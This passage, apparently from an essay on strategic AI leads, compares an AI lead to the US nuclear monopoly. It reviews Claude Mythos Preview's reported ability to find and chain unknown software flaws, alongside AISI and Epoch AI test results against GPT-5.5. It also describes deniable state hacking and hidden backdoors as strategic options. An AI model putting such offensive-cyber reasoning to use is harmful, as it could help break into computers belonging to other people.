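But an AI lead would differ from a nuclear monopoly in ways that could help the leader. AI could help to build better AI for as long as the monopoly lasted. A leader could also use AI in small, deniable ways. Truman could destroy Moscow or leave it alone, but a modern president could use AI to read a rival's messages or disable its radar. Because this needn't kill anybody, the moral reluctance that protected the Soviet Union might not protect a country from hacking.

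Other differences would help the follower. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1946, while China and Russia now have many. Unlike the atomic bomb, AI is also a commercial product, so a follower can rent some of the leader's best systems.

### Claude Mythos Preview's lead in hacking

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, shows what a company could do with a lead in a militarily useful kind of AI. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. It could also combine several flaws into one attack. A hostile government with exclusive access to such a model could have used those flaws to break into an enormous number of computers.

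Anthropic instead used its lead for defence, giving selected organisations access and up to $100 million in credits so that they could repair their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the latest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

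A sudden, large increase in spending on looking for flaws may explain these figures as much as Mythos does. Epoch AI thinks older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

Mythos Preview's advantage was much clearer in writing attacks that exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out within weeks, was about three months ahead of the trend. On these estimates, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by about four months of normal progress.

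The first comparisons made the gap look smaller. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. AISI then tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). These results came out on April 30, only 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

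That test used an early version of Mythos Preview. A newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts when AISI tested it, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had managed before, in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely, but the newer version is also well ahead in Epoch AI's wider set of tests.

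The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of improvements in programming and working independently. OpenAI could therefore get close to Claude Mythos without copying a special hacking method, and any other company that catches up in general ability should get much of the hacking ability too. Chinese developers were further behind, with no equivalent expected before the end of 2026.

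The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them, so the tests provide little evidence about whether it could break into a nuclear command system. A lead in hacking also loses value once others know about it. Once Anthropic's partners repaired a flaw, attackers could no longer use it against computers with the repair installed, even if they had been saving it for a war. A government that kept such a model secret could have exploited the same flaws until someone else found them, and could have installed backdoors that would still work after its rivals caught up.
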